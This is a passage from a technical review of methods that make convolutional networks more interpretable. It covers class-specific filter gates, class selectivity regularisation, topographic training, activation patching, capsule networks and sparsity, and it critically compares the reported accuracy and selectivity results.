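Reserving filters for whole classes instead of object parts avoids this naming problem, because classes already have names and every classification data set includes labels for them. Two experiments from 2020 seem to conflict on how much this reduces accuracy. In one, filters became more specific to classes and accuracy held up on two of three data sets. In the other, accuracy fell whenever training made units more class-selective, in one case to about half its original level.

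### A gate between filters and classes

In an ordinary network each filter responds to many classes, and each class activates many filters. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, call this filter-class entanglement. To reduce it, they attach a table of weights between 0 and 1, the class-specific gate, to the last convolutional layer. The table has a row for each class and a column for each filter, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the network. With two classes and three filters, it might look like this:

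| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

A gated pass multiplies each feature map by its filter's weight in the row for the image's true class. If the three filters respond to a photograph of a dog with 4, 5 and 6, the next layer receives 0, 1.5 and 6. The network then has to recognise the dog mainly from filter 3, so training strengthens whatever filter 3 picks up from dogs.

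Every filter must have a weight of 1 for at least one class. To ensure this, the method divides each filter's column by its largest entry after every training step, then clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. A sparsity term penalises the sum of all the weights if it exceeds a limit g. In the example the sum is 3.3, and the lowest possible sum is 3, because each of the three filters needs at least one weight of 1. Setting g to 3 would push filter 2 towards responding to cats alone, while a higher limit would let similar classes share it.

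Nobody knows the true class of a new image, so the finished network has to work without the gate. Training therefore needs ungated passes too, and the full training error has three parts:

Loss = E(ungated) + λ₁ · E(gated) + λ₂ · (penalty for gate weights above g)

Here E is the usual classification error, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three parts. The gate blocks most filters, so the gated pass gives a much weaker training signal than the ungated one. Liang and colleagues therefore alternate between the two passes by epoch (one run through all the training images) rather than minimising all three parts at once. On CIFAR-10, one epoch in three is gated. On Pascal VOC, training starts with ten ungated epochs, after which two in three are gated. Accuracy swings at first, but they report that it ends slightly higher than when they train on both passes together.

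### What the gate achieved

All three networks in the main experiments are residual networks. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Network and data | Classes | Ordinary | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, Pascal VOC animals | 6 | 84.47 | 85.18 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.69 | 91.92 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1,000 | 69.76 | 67.84 |

On CIFAR-10, the gated network classified 23 more of the 10,000 test images correctly than the ordinary one. Liang and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varied between training runs, so it is safest to treat this as no change. Their Pascal VOC comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because they froze more of the pretrained layers in the gated network than in the ordinary one. On ImageNet, accuracy was almost two percentage points lower with the gate.

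On CIFAR-10 the gate weights reached their lowest possible sum, so each of the 64 filters served a single class. That was impossible on ImageNet because 512 filters had to cover 1,000 classes. The weights there added up to about 0.8 per class, so well over a hundred classes had no filter at full weight.

To test whether the filters had specialised, Liang and colleagues averaged each filter's feature map and calculated the mutual information between that average and the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows a frog. They took each filter's highest value across the classes, then averaged these values over all filters. *PICNN* later used the same score for its own comparisons. On CIFAR-10 the score was 0.112 for ordinary filters and 0.160 for gated ones. The maximum is 0.325, the entropy of a question whose answer is yes one time in ten, so the ordinary filters reached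 about a third of the maximum and the gated ones about half.

The team also reports a rise from 0.551 to 0.626 on ImageNet, but with 1,000 equally common classes, the measure as published can't exceed about 0.008. Either the team calculated the measure differently or the estimates failed, so the ImageNet scores are not evidence that filters specialised.

Removing filters is a better test than a mutual-information score because it shows whether the network needs them. When Liang and colleagues deleted the filters whose gate weight for "plane" exceeded 0.5, the CIFAR-10 network could no longer recognise planes. The ordinary network still recognised planes after they deleted the 10% of its filters that responded most to that class. This shows that the network with reserved filters relies on them to recognise planes and has no substitute for them.

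Gated filters were also better at locating objects. Liang and colleagues outlined the area where a single filter responded strongly and compared it with the animal's true outline. For cats, the average IoU rose from 0.38 to 0.47, and the share of images with an IoU of at least 0.3 rose from 70% to 86%. Combining all the filters into one map gave a smaller gain, from 0.37 to 0.40. These are the Pascal VOC networks with different frozen layers, so the gate may not account for all of the improvement. The comparison also used the outline of the whole animal, which suits a filter for the class "cat" but doesn't show whether the filter detects ears, fur or both.

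The last application was spotting adversarial images. These usually resemble their original class in the lower layers and the attacker's chosen class in the upper ones, and Liang and colleagues expected class-specific filters to expose the mismatch. They trained a separate random forest classifier to detect the mismatch from the average responses in every layer. With the largest training set, class-specific filters lowered its error rate slightly for each of three standard attacks, from 4.15% to 3.84%, from 4.08% to 3.25% and from 6.46% to 5.87%.

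### A rerun, and a way to cheat

To compare *PICNN* with earlier methods, Guo and colleagues trained gated networks themselves and got much worse results. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with the gate reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary network. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on STL-10 and 0.1 on Pascal VOC Part. The mutual-information score, which the gate should raise, was lower than in the ordinary network on all three data sets (0.132 compared with 0.191 on CIFAR-10).

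The removal test held up better. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 83.0% to 65.9% when Guo and colleagues removed the filters reserved for the image's class, while the ordinary network lost only 0.2 points when they removed randomly assigned filters. They were promoting a rival method and started from pretrained weights with different training settings, so the 12-point loss may be due as much to tuning as to the gate. But it does mean that other users can't count on losing as little accuracy as in the original experiment.

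Guo and colleagues also found a flaw in a gate that uses the true label. Suppose every filter gives the same output for every image, with filter 1 reserved for cats and filter 3 for dogs. In a gated pass, the gate turns off filter 3 for cats and filter 1 for dogs, so the final layers can determine the class from which filter is off. The gated error can then fall to zero without any filter learning to tell the animals apart. When Guo and colleagues used true labels in their own design, the gated error quickly dropped to zero. They fixed this by choosing the gate's row at random, using the class probabilities that the network predicts in the ungated pass.

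The gate of Liang and colleagues also uses the true label. Nobody has shown that their networks relied on this leak, and the experiment with planes suggests that at least some filters specialised. Still, the leak could explain why the gate sometimes does little harm to accuracy, because a network that gets the answer from the gate needs to change its filters less.

With the fix, *PICNN* produced more specific filters and lost almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10, where it reached 95.1%. Removing a class's filters cut accuracy to 33.3%. The loss from the method was larger on datasets with more classes. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and from 61.9% to 55.5% on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

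### The class selectivity index

The other experiment of 2020 treats selectivity as a quantity to turn up or down. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, average a unit's feature map over all positions and then over all images of each class. The class with the highest average is the unit's favourite. The class selectivity index compares it with the rest:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

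where μ_max is the average for the favourite class and μ_rest is the average over the other classes. If a unit's averages are 6 for cats, 2 for dogs and 1 for cars, μ_rest is 1.5 and the index is 4.5/7.5, or 0.6. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. An index of 0.35 means that the favourite class gets about twice the response of the others.

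Because the index changes smoothly with the weights, it can go straight into the training error:

Loss = E − α · S

S is the mean index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers so that wide layers don't dominate. It excludes the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective. The only setting is the coefficient α, which rewards selectivity when positive and penalises it when negative. At α = 1, for example, raising the mean index by 0.1 reduces the training loss as much as lowering the classification error by 0.1.

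Earlier researchers had mostly studied selectivity by ablation, which means setting a unit's output to zero in a trained network and measuring how much performance drops. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. It can also mislead when several units do the same job, because removing any one of them has little effect.

### Turning selectivity down and up

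The main experiment used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, with 20 training runs for each value of α. An ordinary network had a mean index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. At α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. At α = −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. Accuracy dropped below the ordinary network's only when the index fell below about 0.10.

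Reducing selectivity in networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not improve accuracy, and lowered it only slightly. In ResNet20, a 2.5-fold reduction had no effect on accuracy, and a 20-fold reduction lowered it by about two percentage points. In VGG16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by half a point and a tenfold reduction by about one.

Increasing selectivity hurt performance in all three networks. In ResNet18, accuracy fell measurably at the smallest strength tested, α = 0.1, and had dropped to about 25% at α = 5. ResNet20 was more sensitive, losing five points of accuracy by α = 0.7.

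Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two simple explanations. Many units in the ResNet20 networks had died, meaning that they no longer responded to any image, which might well have lowered accuracy. But when a variant of ReLU that lets some negative values through revived every unit, accuracy barely recovered. Units might also have raised their index by responding to almost no images, but at α = 0.7 most still responded to at least 80% of images.

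### Had selectivity merely moved?

A network could lower every unit's selectivity index without losing any selectivity by rotating the layer, so that directions combining several units become selective instead of single units. The rotation experiments on AlexNet showed that this needn't affect the predictions. Leavitt and Morcos checked for such a rotation in two ways.

The first check used canonical correlation analysis, which measures the distance between two layers while ignoring rotations and other reversible linear mixing. The distance between a layer and its rotated copy is zero. Two networks with different random starting points are never exact copies, so Leavitt and Morcos first measured the distances among the 20 networks trained with the same penalty, and then the distances from these networks to ordinary ones. If the penalty had only caused a rotation, the two sets of distances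 should have been similar. The distances to ordinary networks were larger at every penalty strength in ResNet20, and at every strength except the weakest, α = −0.1, in ResNet18.

This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the layers, but not that the extra change was a loss of selectivity. To test for that loss, the second check used one set of images to search for the rotation of each layer that gave the highest mean index, then measured the index on another set. If selectivity had moved into mixtures of units, the search should have recovered it. The recovered index was higher than that of the units themselves, as expected from a search for the maximum, but it fell as the penalty grew stronger. Leavitt and Morcos call the recovered index an upper bound, though the search might miss the best rotation.

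In the last two convolutional layers of both ResNet18 and ResNet20, however, the recovered index was nearly the same regardless of the penalty's strength. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to how close these layers are to the output. This is plausible, since the output layer has to distinguish the classes using weighted mixtures of the last layer's units. So near the output, where Liang and colleagues placed their gate, this check does not rule out that selectivity had moved off the units.

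### Why one cost is small and the other large

Accuracy was unchanged with the gate but fell by five points with the selectivity term at a moderate strength. Both teams trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, so the choice of network and data can't explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that the gate acts on the last convolutional layer, while the selectivity term acts on all of them. Early layers detect edges and textures that many classes share, so reserving their filters for one class makes little sense. Leavitt and Morcos tested part of this explanation by applying the term to only the first three or only the last three layers. Rewarding selectivity immediately lowered accuracy in both cases, including in the last three layers, where they had thought it might help. So the harm isn't confined to early layers. They did not test the last convolutional layer alone, and selectivity might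 do little harm to accuracy there.

The ungated pass may also explain why the gate does less damage than the selectivity term, though the evidence for this is thinner. In two epochs out of three on CIFAR-10, the gated network trains exactly like an ordinary one, which gives it time to repair any damage, whereas the selectivity term applies throughout training. The gate is also less strict. It requires only that a class be recognisable from its own filters, and those filters can still respond to other classes in the ungated pass. The selectivity term rewards every further reduction in those responses. Liang and colleagues compared alternating passes with simultaneous ones, but neither team tested how the share of gated epochs affects accuracy, so this explanation is an inference.

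Gates probably reduce accuracy more when there are more classes. Liang and colleagues lost accuracy only on ImageNet, but there they also used a different network and a different number of filters per class. *PICNN* gives better evidence, because the same type of network lost 0.1, 3.1 and 6.4 points with 10, 100 and 200 classes, though the images differed too. The selectivity term, by contrast, did more damage on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 than on the 200 of Tiny ImageNet. No experiment has varied only the number of classes.

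It is also unclear whether the two methods made filters equally selective. Liang and colleagues measured mutual information, Leavitt and Morcos measured the index, and neither reported the other's score. Liang and colleagues also published results for one setting per data set, while Leavitt and Morcos tested a range. The gate may reduce accuracy only a little because it changes the filters less. That would fit the rerun by Guo and colleagues, in which the gated network classified just 50.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when it used only the classes' own filters.

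### When selective units help

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) reviews the ablation studies, which had already produced conflicting results. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was unrelated to its importance for accuracy on new images, or that more selective units mattered less. Amjad and colleagues confirmed this for single units the same year, but found that selectivity could be beneficial when they removed units in groups. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, also in 2018, found that removing a selective unit could lower accuracy on some classes and raise it on others, so overall accuracy could stay the same even when the unit mattered.

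Ranadive and colleagues asked why selective units appear if networks don't need them. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured the index after every epoch. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block of layers.

The effect of penalising selectivity depended on timing. A penalty on the early and middle layers from the start of training (α = −20) kept accuracy below normal for as long as it stayed on. The same penalty had almost no effect on accuracy when it began after one epoch or later. When it was applied for the first four epochs and then removed, the network recovered by about epoch 20. Selective units in these layers therefore seem to help a network early in training, and most of those that remain at the end no longer seem to be needed. However, rewarding selectivity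 during the first epoch lowered accuracy, even when the reward was mild.

Researchers do not yet know why networks need selective units in the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network at this stage behaves almost like a single linear layer, which would let late layers pass on crude class signals from early ones. They found that early and late layers responded to images much more similarly during the first epochs than afterwards. This evidence is correlational, and they present the explanation as speculation.

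Their ablation results are also relevant to where to put a gate. In the trained network, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random units in the early and middle layers, but more damage in the last block. An ordinary network thus already relies on class-selective units near its output, and a gate there strengthens what training already produces.

*Flat oceans* (November 2026) examines how selective units affect a network's weights. A ReLU unit that responds to few images places few constraints on its incoming weights, because its output for all other images stays at zero when the weights change slightly. If a unit has 100 incoming weights plus a constant and responds to 30 training images, small changes in at least 71 independent directions leave its output the same for every training image. The paper counts these free directions in small networks, including convolutional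 ones trained on digits. Free directions help explain why very different weights can give the same predictions, but they don't show whether selectivity improves accuracy.

### Selectivity and robustness

Class selectivity can reduce accuracy on damaged images as well as clean ones. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested their networks on images with everyday damage such as noise and blur. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on damaged images rose from 13.5% in the ordinary network to 17% at α = −2. Lower selectivity improved accuracy on all 15 kinds of damage.

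For adversarial attacks, the effect was reversed. The more selective a network was, the better it resisted them, apparently in part because its output changed less in response to tiny changes in the image. Training a network to withstand attacks also raised its selectivity, while training it on heavily altered images to cope with everyday damage lowered it.

The gated network was also harder to attack. Liang and colleagues tried two attacks that search for damaging changes to an image without access to the network's weights, one of which alters only a single pixel. Success rates fell from 14% and 15% in the ordinary network to 2% in the gated one. The right amount of selectivity therefore depends on whether the network is more likely to encounter images degraded by bad weather or deliberate attacks.

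### A class is only one kind of concept

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that researchers should be careful about explaining networks through single units. Their results support that conclusion for class selectivity, but they are much weaker evidence about concepts such as "wheel", "striped" or "animal", because a unit can match one of these perfectly and still have a low class selectivity index.

Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals. A unit that responds with 1 to every animal and 0 to everything else has a μ_max of 1 and a μ_rest of 5/9, so its index is 0.29. A perfect detector for cars and trucks scores 0.8. The animal unit detects its concept equally well, but training that rewards class selectivity would push it to respond to only one of the six animals. This may be one reason why such training hurts performance, since features that several classes share help tell those classes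 from the rest, but neither team tested this.

A high index also doesn't guarantee that a unit stands for a single concept. A unit that responds only to cows has an index of 1 even if it reacts to horns in some photographs and to pasture in others. Leavitt and Morcos note that a unit that responds to just ten cat images and nothing else also scores 1, though it misses nearly every cat. A gate assigns a filter to "cow" without specifying what the filter should detect about cows. The filter's label is therefore reliable only if the class itself is the concept of interest.

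Recent work on other architectures often uses "selective" in this broader sense. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares "Rosetta neurons", which recur across separately trained models, with other units in a language model and an image model, neither convolutional. In a small sample, the images or texts that most strongly activate a Rosetta neuron appear to share a single theme more often than those for other units, though the theme need not be a class. The paper cautions that this sample is not evidence on its own, but it fits the paper's broader measurements.

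Finding out how class selectivity affects concept detectors would require counting them in networks trained with different values of α. Leavitt and Morcos measured only class selectivity and accuracy, and Liang and colleagues compared their filters with outlines of whole animals. The ResNet18 with lower selectivity and higher accuracy may therefore have had more units for shared concepts such as "animal", or fewer units for every kind of concept.

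## Building in structure without concept labels

Reserving a filter for a part or a class fixes in advance what kind of thing it should detect. A looser approach constrains only how units relate to one another, and what each unit detects depends on the training images. Topographic training is one such approach, modelled on the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells tend to respond to similar things. Cells that respond to faces, for instance, lie close together. In an ordinary convolutional layer, filter 12 is no more likely to resemble filter 13 than filter 200. Topographic training gives each unit a position on an imaginary sheet and adds a penalty when neighbouring units have different weights.

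### Arranging filters on a sheet

Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, lay out a layer's filters on a grid that is as close to square as possible. A layer with 256 filters becomes a 16-by-16 sheet, and each cell holds all the weights of one filter. Pick one weight position, such as the top left corner of every filter's first channel. It has one value per cell, and together these values form a small image. The method blurs this image by shrinking it to a third of its size in each direction and enlarging it again, then compares the blurred copy with the original:

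L_topo = −(1/N) Σ_i (C_i · C′_i) / (‖C_i‖ ‖C′_i‖)

Here C_i is the image for weight position i, C′_i is its blurred copy and N is the number of positions. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two images have the same pattern, regardless of their overall strength. Training minimises the classification error plus τ · L_topo, where τ sets the strength of the constraint.

For example, suppose 36 filters are arranged on a 6-by-6 sheet, and at one weight position half have the value +1 and half −1. Suppose also that blurring replaces each 3-by-3 block with its average. If all the +1 filters are on the left and all the −1 filters on the right, blurring changes nothing, so the similarity is 1 and the loss is −1. If the two values alternate like a checkerboard, each block averages +1/9 or −1/9, so the similarity is 1/9 and the loss is about −0.11.

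Both sheets contain the same weights, so a network can lower this loss just by moving filters around on the sheet and adjusting later layers to match, without any filter detecting anything new. In practice, training also makes the units more alike. Deb and colleagues found that effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary, fell as the layers became more topographic. Reordering units can't change this measure.

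The loss depends on the choice of axes, so it is the kind of inductive bias that the theorem of Locatello and colleagues requires. But it favours axes on which neighbouring units resemble each other, so a patch of units that all respond to both dogs and cars satisfies it as well as a patch that responds only to dogs.

### Accuracy and similarity to the brain

Deb and colleagues trained residual networks on ImageNet, applying the loss to every convolutional layer inside the residual blocks. They report that ResNet-18's accuracy was 7% lower than the ordinary version's, or 3% lower when they applied the loss at only eight places in the network. At the strongest setting, τ = 50, accuracy fell by 25%. Earlier topographic networks had done worse, and accuracy had fallen by 41% in one that blends the activity of neighbouring filters. A ResNet-50 with a weak constraint (τ = 1) was about as accurate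 as an ordinary ResNet-18, a much smaller network.

The team compared the networks with brains using BrainScore, a set of benchmarks that test, among other things, how well a network's activations predict recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people. The table gives average scores for four regions of the visual cortex, from the earliest (V1) to the latest (IT). TDANN is an earlier topographic network, and the setting τ = 10 comes closest to its degree of topography.

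| Network | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.691 | 0.304 | 0.235 | 0.595 |
| Topographic ResNet-18, τ = 10 | 0.712 | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.572 |
| TDANN | 0.693 | 0.178 | 0.279 | 0.426 |

Deb and colleagues emphasise that the new network beats TDANN in every region. However, while five of the six topographic versions of ResNet-18 scored higher than the ordinary version for V4, only one did for IT, the region most involved in recognising objects, and none did for V2. Topography itself therefore doesn't reliably make a convolutional network more similar to the brain.

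Topography produces brain-like maps. In the topographic ResNet-18, units that preferred faces lay in much the same places as those that preferred bodies (map similarity 0.79) and away from those that preferred scenes (−0.41). Deb and colleagues conclude that topography can make networks more interpretable. The maps show where selective units are, which would help someone find the face units, but a unit in the face region could still respond to several other things.

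### Single units in a small convolutional network

Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, looked at single units. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and arranged the 121 units of a layer near the output on an 11-by-11 grid. One version of their loss penalised differences between neighbouring units' incoming weights, and the other penalised differences between their responses to the same images.

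Units responded to more images with the weight penalty than in the ordinary network, and the number rose as the penalty got stronger. We would expect the number to fall if each unit were narrowing down to one specific concept. The increase doesn't prove that the units became more mixed, since a perfect detector for animals would respond to 60% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 78% to between 74% and 77% with the weight penalty, but the networks were more robust to noise that Truong and Hasson added to their weights, presumably because similar units can substitute for one another.

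Training reduced the penalty on activity in an unintended way, by making some pairs of units almost identical and leaving the rest largely unrelated. As a result, the sheet had a striped pattern and no smooth regions. At the strongest setting, about 21% of all pairs were almost perfectly correlated.

### An audit with vision transformers

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested directly whether topography makes single units more selective. They used vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them through attention. They trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with three random starting points for each of three penalty strengths. Each of the network's 12 blocks had a 16-by-24 sheet of units.

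Their loss is simpler than the one in *TopoNets*, which they credit to the wrong authors. It adds up the squared differences between the weights of adjacent units:

L_topo = α Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖²

Halving every weight cuts this penalty to a quarter but leaves the cosine version unchanged, so part of this penalty's effect may come from shrinking the weights.

To measure selectivity, Ranka and colleagues calculated how a unit's activity is spread over the 100 classes. The score is (H_max − H)/H_max, where H is the entropy of that spread and H_max is the largest possible entropy, log 100. Like the class selectivity index, it runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (a single class). A unit that responds equally to ten classes and to no others scores 0.5.

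| Penalty α | Accuracy (%) | Selectivity | Patching ratio | Distance between top units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2 | 0.234 | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 61.4 | 0.235 | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1 | 59.6 | 0.236 | 2.79 | 9.95 |

Selectivity hardly changed. Scores of 0.234 and 0.236 both correspond to a unit that responds equally to about 34 classes. The share of units above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, or from one unit to three in a layer of 384.

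Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that a score based on classes can miss better detectors for textures or parts that classes share. The result also might not carry over to convolutional networks, where ReLU encourages concepts to line up with single units. The layers they constrained have no such function directly after them, so single units there were less likely to match concepts even before the constraint. They list convolutional networks as future work.

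### Patching

The fourth column of the table comes from activation patching, which tests whether a network uses particular units. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe the standard procedure in *Unboxing the Black Box*. A researcher runs the network on an input it handles correctly and saves the activations, then runs it on an altered input that leads to a wrong answer. The researcher repeats the second run but overwrites selected activations with the saved ones. If the correct answer returns, those saved activations carried information that the network uses. Ablation, by contrast, only removes activations.

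In a variant, Ranka and colleagues picked the 16 units that responded most strongly to each of 20 classes. They recorded these units' values on an image of the class, patched them into the network while it processed an image of another class, and measured how far the class score moved. They repeated this with 16 random units. In one network with α = 1, patching the top units for one class moved the score by 1.28 and patching random units moved it by 0.34, a ratio of 3.77. The ratio averaged 2.79 over all classes and networks at α = 1, compared with 1.68 without the penalty.

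They describe this as evidence that topographic clusters are "causally sufficient" for predicting a class, which is too strong. A set of units would be sufficient if patching it made the network predict the class, but the ratio measures only how far the score moved, in either direction. The choice of units also favours a high ratio. Units that respond strongly to a class usually have very different values on other images, so overwriting them changes more than overwriting random units, even in an ordinary network. If the penalty increased that contrast, the ratio would rise even if later layers used the units in the same way.

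Calling the 16 units a "cluster" also overstates how close together they were. They were chosen by activity rather than position, and at α = 1 they lay only 6.1% closer together than without the penalty. At α = 0.1 they were not meaningfully closer, yet the ratio had already risen to 2.27, so a tighter arrangement on the sheet can't fully explain the increase.

A test that treats the 60 combinations of class and network at each strength as separate measurements gives a p-value below 0.0001, but this overstates the evidence because the measurements come from only three trained networks. A test on the three networks' averages gives p = 0.082. The effect was also much weaker in a smaller transformer with four layers, where the ratio never exceeded 1.42.

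### The difference in accuracy

At α = 1, the topographic network was 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the network trained without the penalty. Internal differences between the two may therefore arise simply because the topographic network learned less. To separate this effect from that of the penalty, one could compare topographic and ordinary networks of equal accuracy, for instance by stopping the more accurate one early, but Ranka and colleagues did not do this.

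They examined the problem only for another result, which used the features of sparse autoencoders to measure superposition. The average number of active features fell by 11% at α = 1, but accuracy alone accounted for 72% of the variation in this number across the nine networks. The number is also puzzling, because the paper describes an autoencoder that keeps 32 features active at a time but reports an average of more than 1,100.

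In the paper's table, the networks at α = 0.1 were as accurate as the ordinary ones, but their patching ratio was clearly higher. Lower accuracy therefore can't explain that first increase, though it might explain some of the further rise to 2.79.

### Why patching and selectivity can disagree

A unit's selectivity depends only on the network up to that unit, but the effect of patching it also depends on everything after it. If later layers give more weight to the unit's output, patching it has more effect, while its selectivity stays the same.

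Patching 16 units together also measures how their effects combine. Suppose each unit alone moves the score for "bus" by 0.1. If eight raise it and eight lower it, patching all 16 has no effect. If all 16 raise it, the score rises by 1.6. Each unit could respond to the same 34 classes in both cases. Ranka and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that topography organises groups of units without changing how selective each one is.

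The audit suggests that a network can come to rely more on the units that respond most to a class while those units still respond to many other classes. Even the claim about reliance needs some caution, because Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that changing a component and seeing the output change isn't enough to establish what the component means.

### Capsules

An older idea is to build the relation between parts and wholes into the network. In the capsule network that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017, a group of units, called a capsule, outputs a vector meant to represent one object or part. The vector's length stands for the probability that the object is present, and its direction stands for properties such as position, size and tilt. If the object moves, only the direction should change.

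Capsules in one layer predict the outputs of those in the next. A nose capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the position and tilt of a face, and a mouth capsule does the same. A procedure called routing by agreement then sets a weight for each prediction, separately for each image. For example, a nose capsule might contribute to a face capsule and a car capsule, with a starting weight of 0.5 for each. The network combines all the predictions for each of these two capsules and compares the result with the nose capsule's prediction. If the match (a dot product) is 1 for the face and 0 for the car, the weights become e/(e + 1) = 0.73 and 0.27. The weights must add up to 1, so raising the face's weight lowers the car's. The procedure repeats this step a few times.

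Capsule networks did well on handwritten digits but never scaled. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) report that the best capsule network reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best convolutional networks and transformers had reached about 90%. They also found that in networks trained on shifted and distorted digits, capsules in the second and third layers effectively had fewer than two capsules in the next layer to route to, so most images took nearly the same route. Only about six of the 16 capsules in the fourth layer ever became active. The lengths of capsules also changed when the digits moved, though they should have stayed constant.

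Mitterreiter and colleagues cite earlier work which found that capsules don't specialise without supervision. Their own results fit this finding, since routing was more varied just before the output layer, where class labels assign each capsule a meaning.

Research on capsule networks continues on a small scale. In *MSPCaps*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) reached about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, roughly one percentage point above the ordinary ResNet20 that Liang and colleagues used. They also tested on digits and small pictures of clothing. They measured accuracy and resistance to attacks, not what individual capsules represent. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) reports that the choice of routing procedure doesn't change the classification in most cases.

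Newer models replace capsules with slots, vectors that compete for regions of the image. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (2026), Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues trained two such models to find objects and their parts, using features from a frozen transformer. At an IoU of at least 0.5, the models located only 2.2% and 1.7% of the human-labelled parts. The team's explanation applies to every method in this group: a chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and legs, or dozens of surfaces, and a training error calculated without labels does not favour the division people would choose.

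### Routing classes to groups of units

*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combines reserved units with forward-forward training, which Hinton proposed in 2022. This method gives each layer its own goal, which is to respond strongly to "positive" inputs and weakly to "negative" ones. A layer's response is the average of its squared activations. Ordinary training instead sends an error signal back from the output through every layer.

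In the version by Tang and colleagues, a positive input is the sum of two examples from the same broad class, and a negative input is the sum of two from different classes. Each class also has its own group of units in every layer, and the groups share no weights. With 300 units and ten classes, for example, 30 units would process only dogs. These units are meant to learn distinctions among dogs, since they don't have to distinguish dogs from trucks. The method needs class labels but no labels for the finer concepts.

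In their main experiment, Tang and colleagues used a small, fully connected network of three layers rather than a convolutional network. They trained it on the outputs of CLIP, a large model of images and text, and left CLIP itself unchanged. They selected units whose 20 most activating images resembled one another. A language model then wrote captions for these images and a one-sentence explanation of what they had in common, and two other language models judged whether each caption fitted the explanation. Averaged over 430 units, the captions fitted for 83% of the images according to one model and 82% according to the other.

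These figures are weak evidence of whether the method works. The selection favoured consistent units, and the evaluation included no comparison with an ordinary network or with random units. The judges saw only the images that activated each unit most, so a unit could get a perfect score even if it responded slightly less strongly to something unrelated. A unit that responded to every dog could also get a perfect score, although it would reflect the class label and not a finer concept.

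Tang and colleagues also trained image classifiers from scratch. These were slightly more accurate than classifiers trained with earlier forward-forward methods, but much less accurate than those trained the ordinary way (75.8% against 87.9% on CIFAR-10, and 49.9% against 65.9% on CIFAR-100). Tang and colleagues did not report unit scores for these classifiers.

### Sparsity and inhibition

Topographic training makes units more alike, whereas two other biases make them less alike. A sparsity penalty increases the training loss as the network's total activity rises, so that only a few units respond to any one image. Lateral inhibition lets an active unit suppress its neighbours, so that units with similar responses compete.

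A sparsity penalty can favour axes that align with concepts. Suppose that each image contains one of two concepts and a layer has two units. If each concept has its own unit, the activations are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and their absolute values sum to 1. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The absolute values now sum to 1.41, so a penalty on this sum is lower for the original axes. Sparse autoencoders rely on the same effect in a separate model. But a unit that responds to airplanes in 1% of images and to dining tables in another 1% is also sparse, and it may let the network use one fewer unit.

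A network with more units should have less need to represent several features in one unit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite work on toy models in which wider layers did have fewer of these polysemantic units, but took more computation. They also cite a finding that networks can mix features in one unit by accident, even when they have units to spare. The evidence is mixed on whether units with a single meaning help or harm performance.

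The simplest way to make units differ is to penalise correlations between them. Truong and Hasson cite several studies where this improved accuracy, whereas strong topography usually reduces it. But uncorrelated units may not match concepts. If the units vary equally, a rotation can mix them without making them correlated, as in the proof by Locatello and colleagues, so the penalty doesn't prevent this.

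## Rotating a layer so that its axes match labelled concepts

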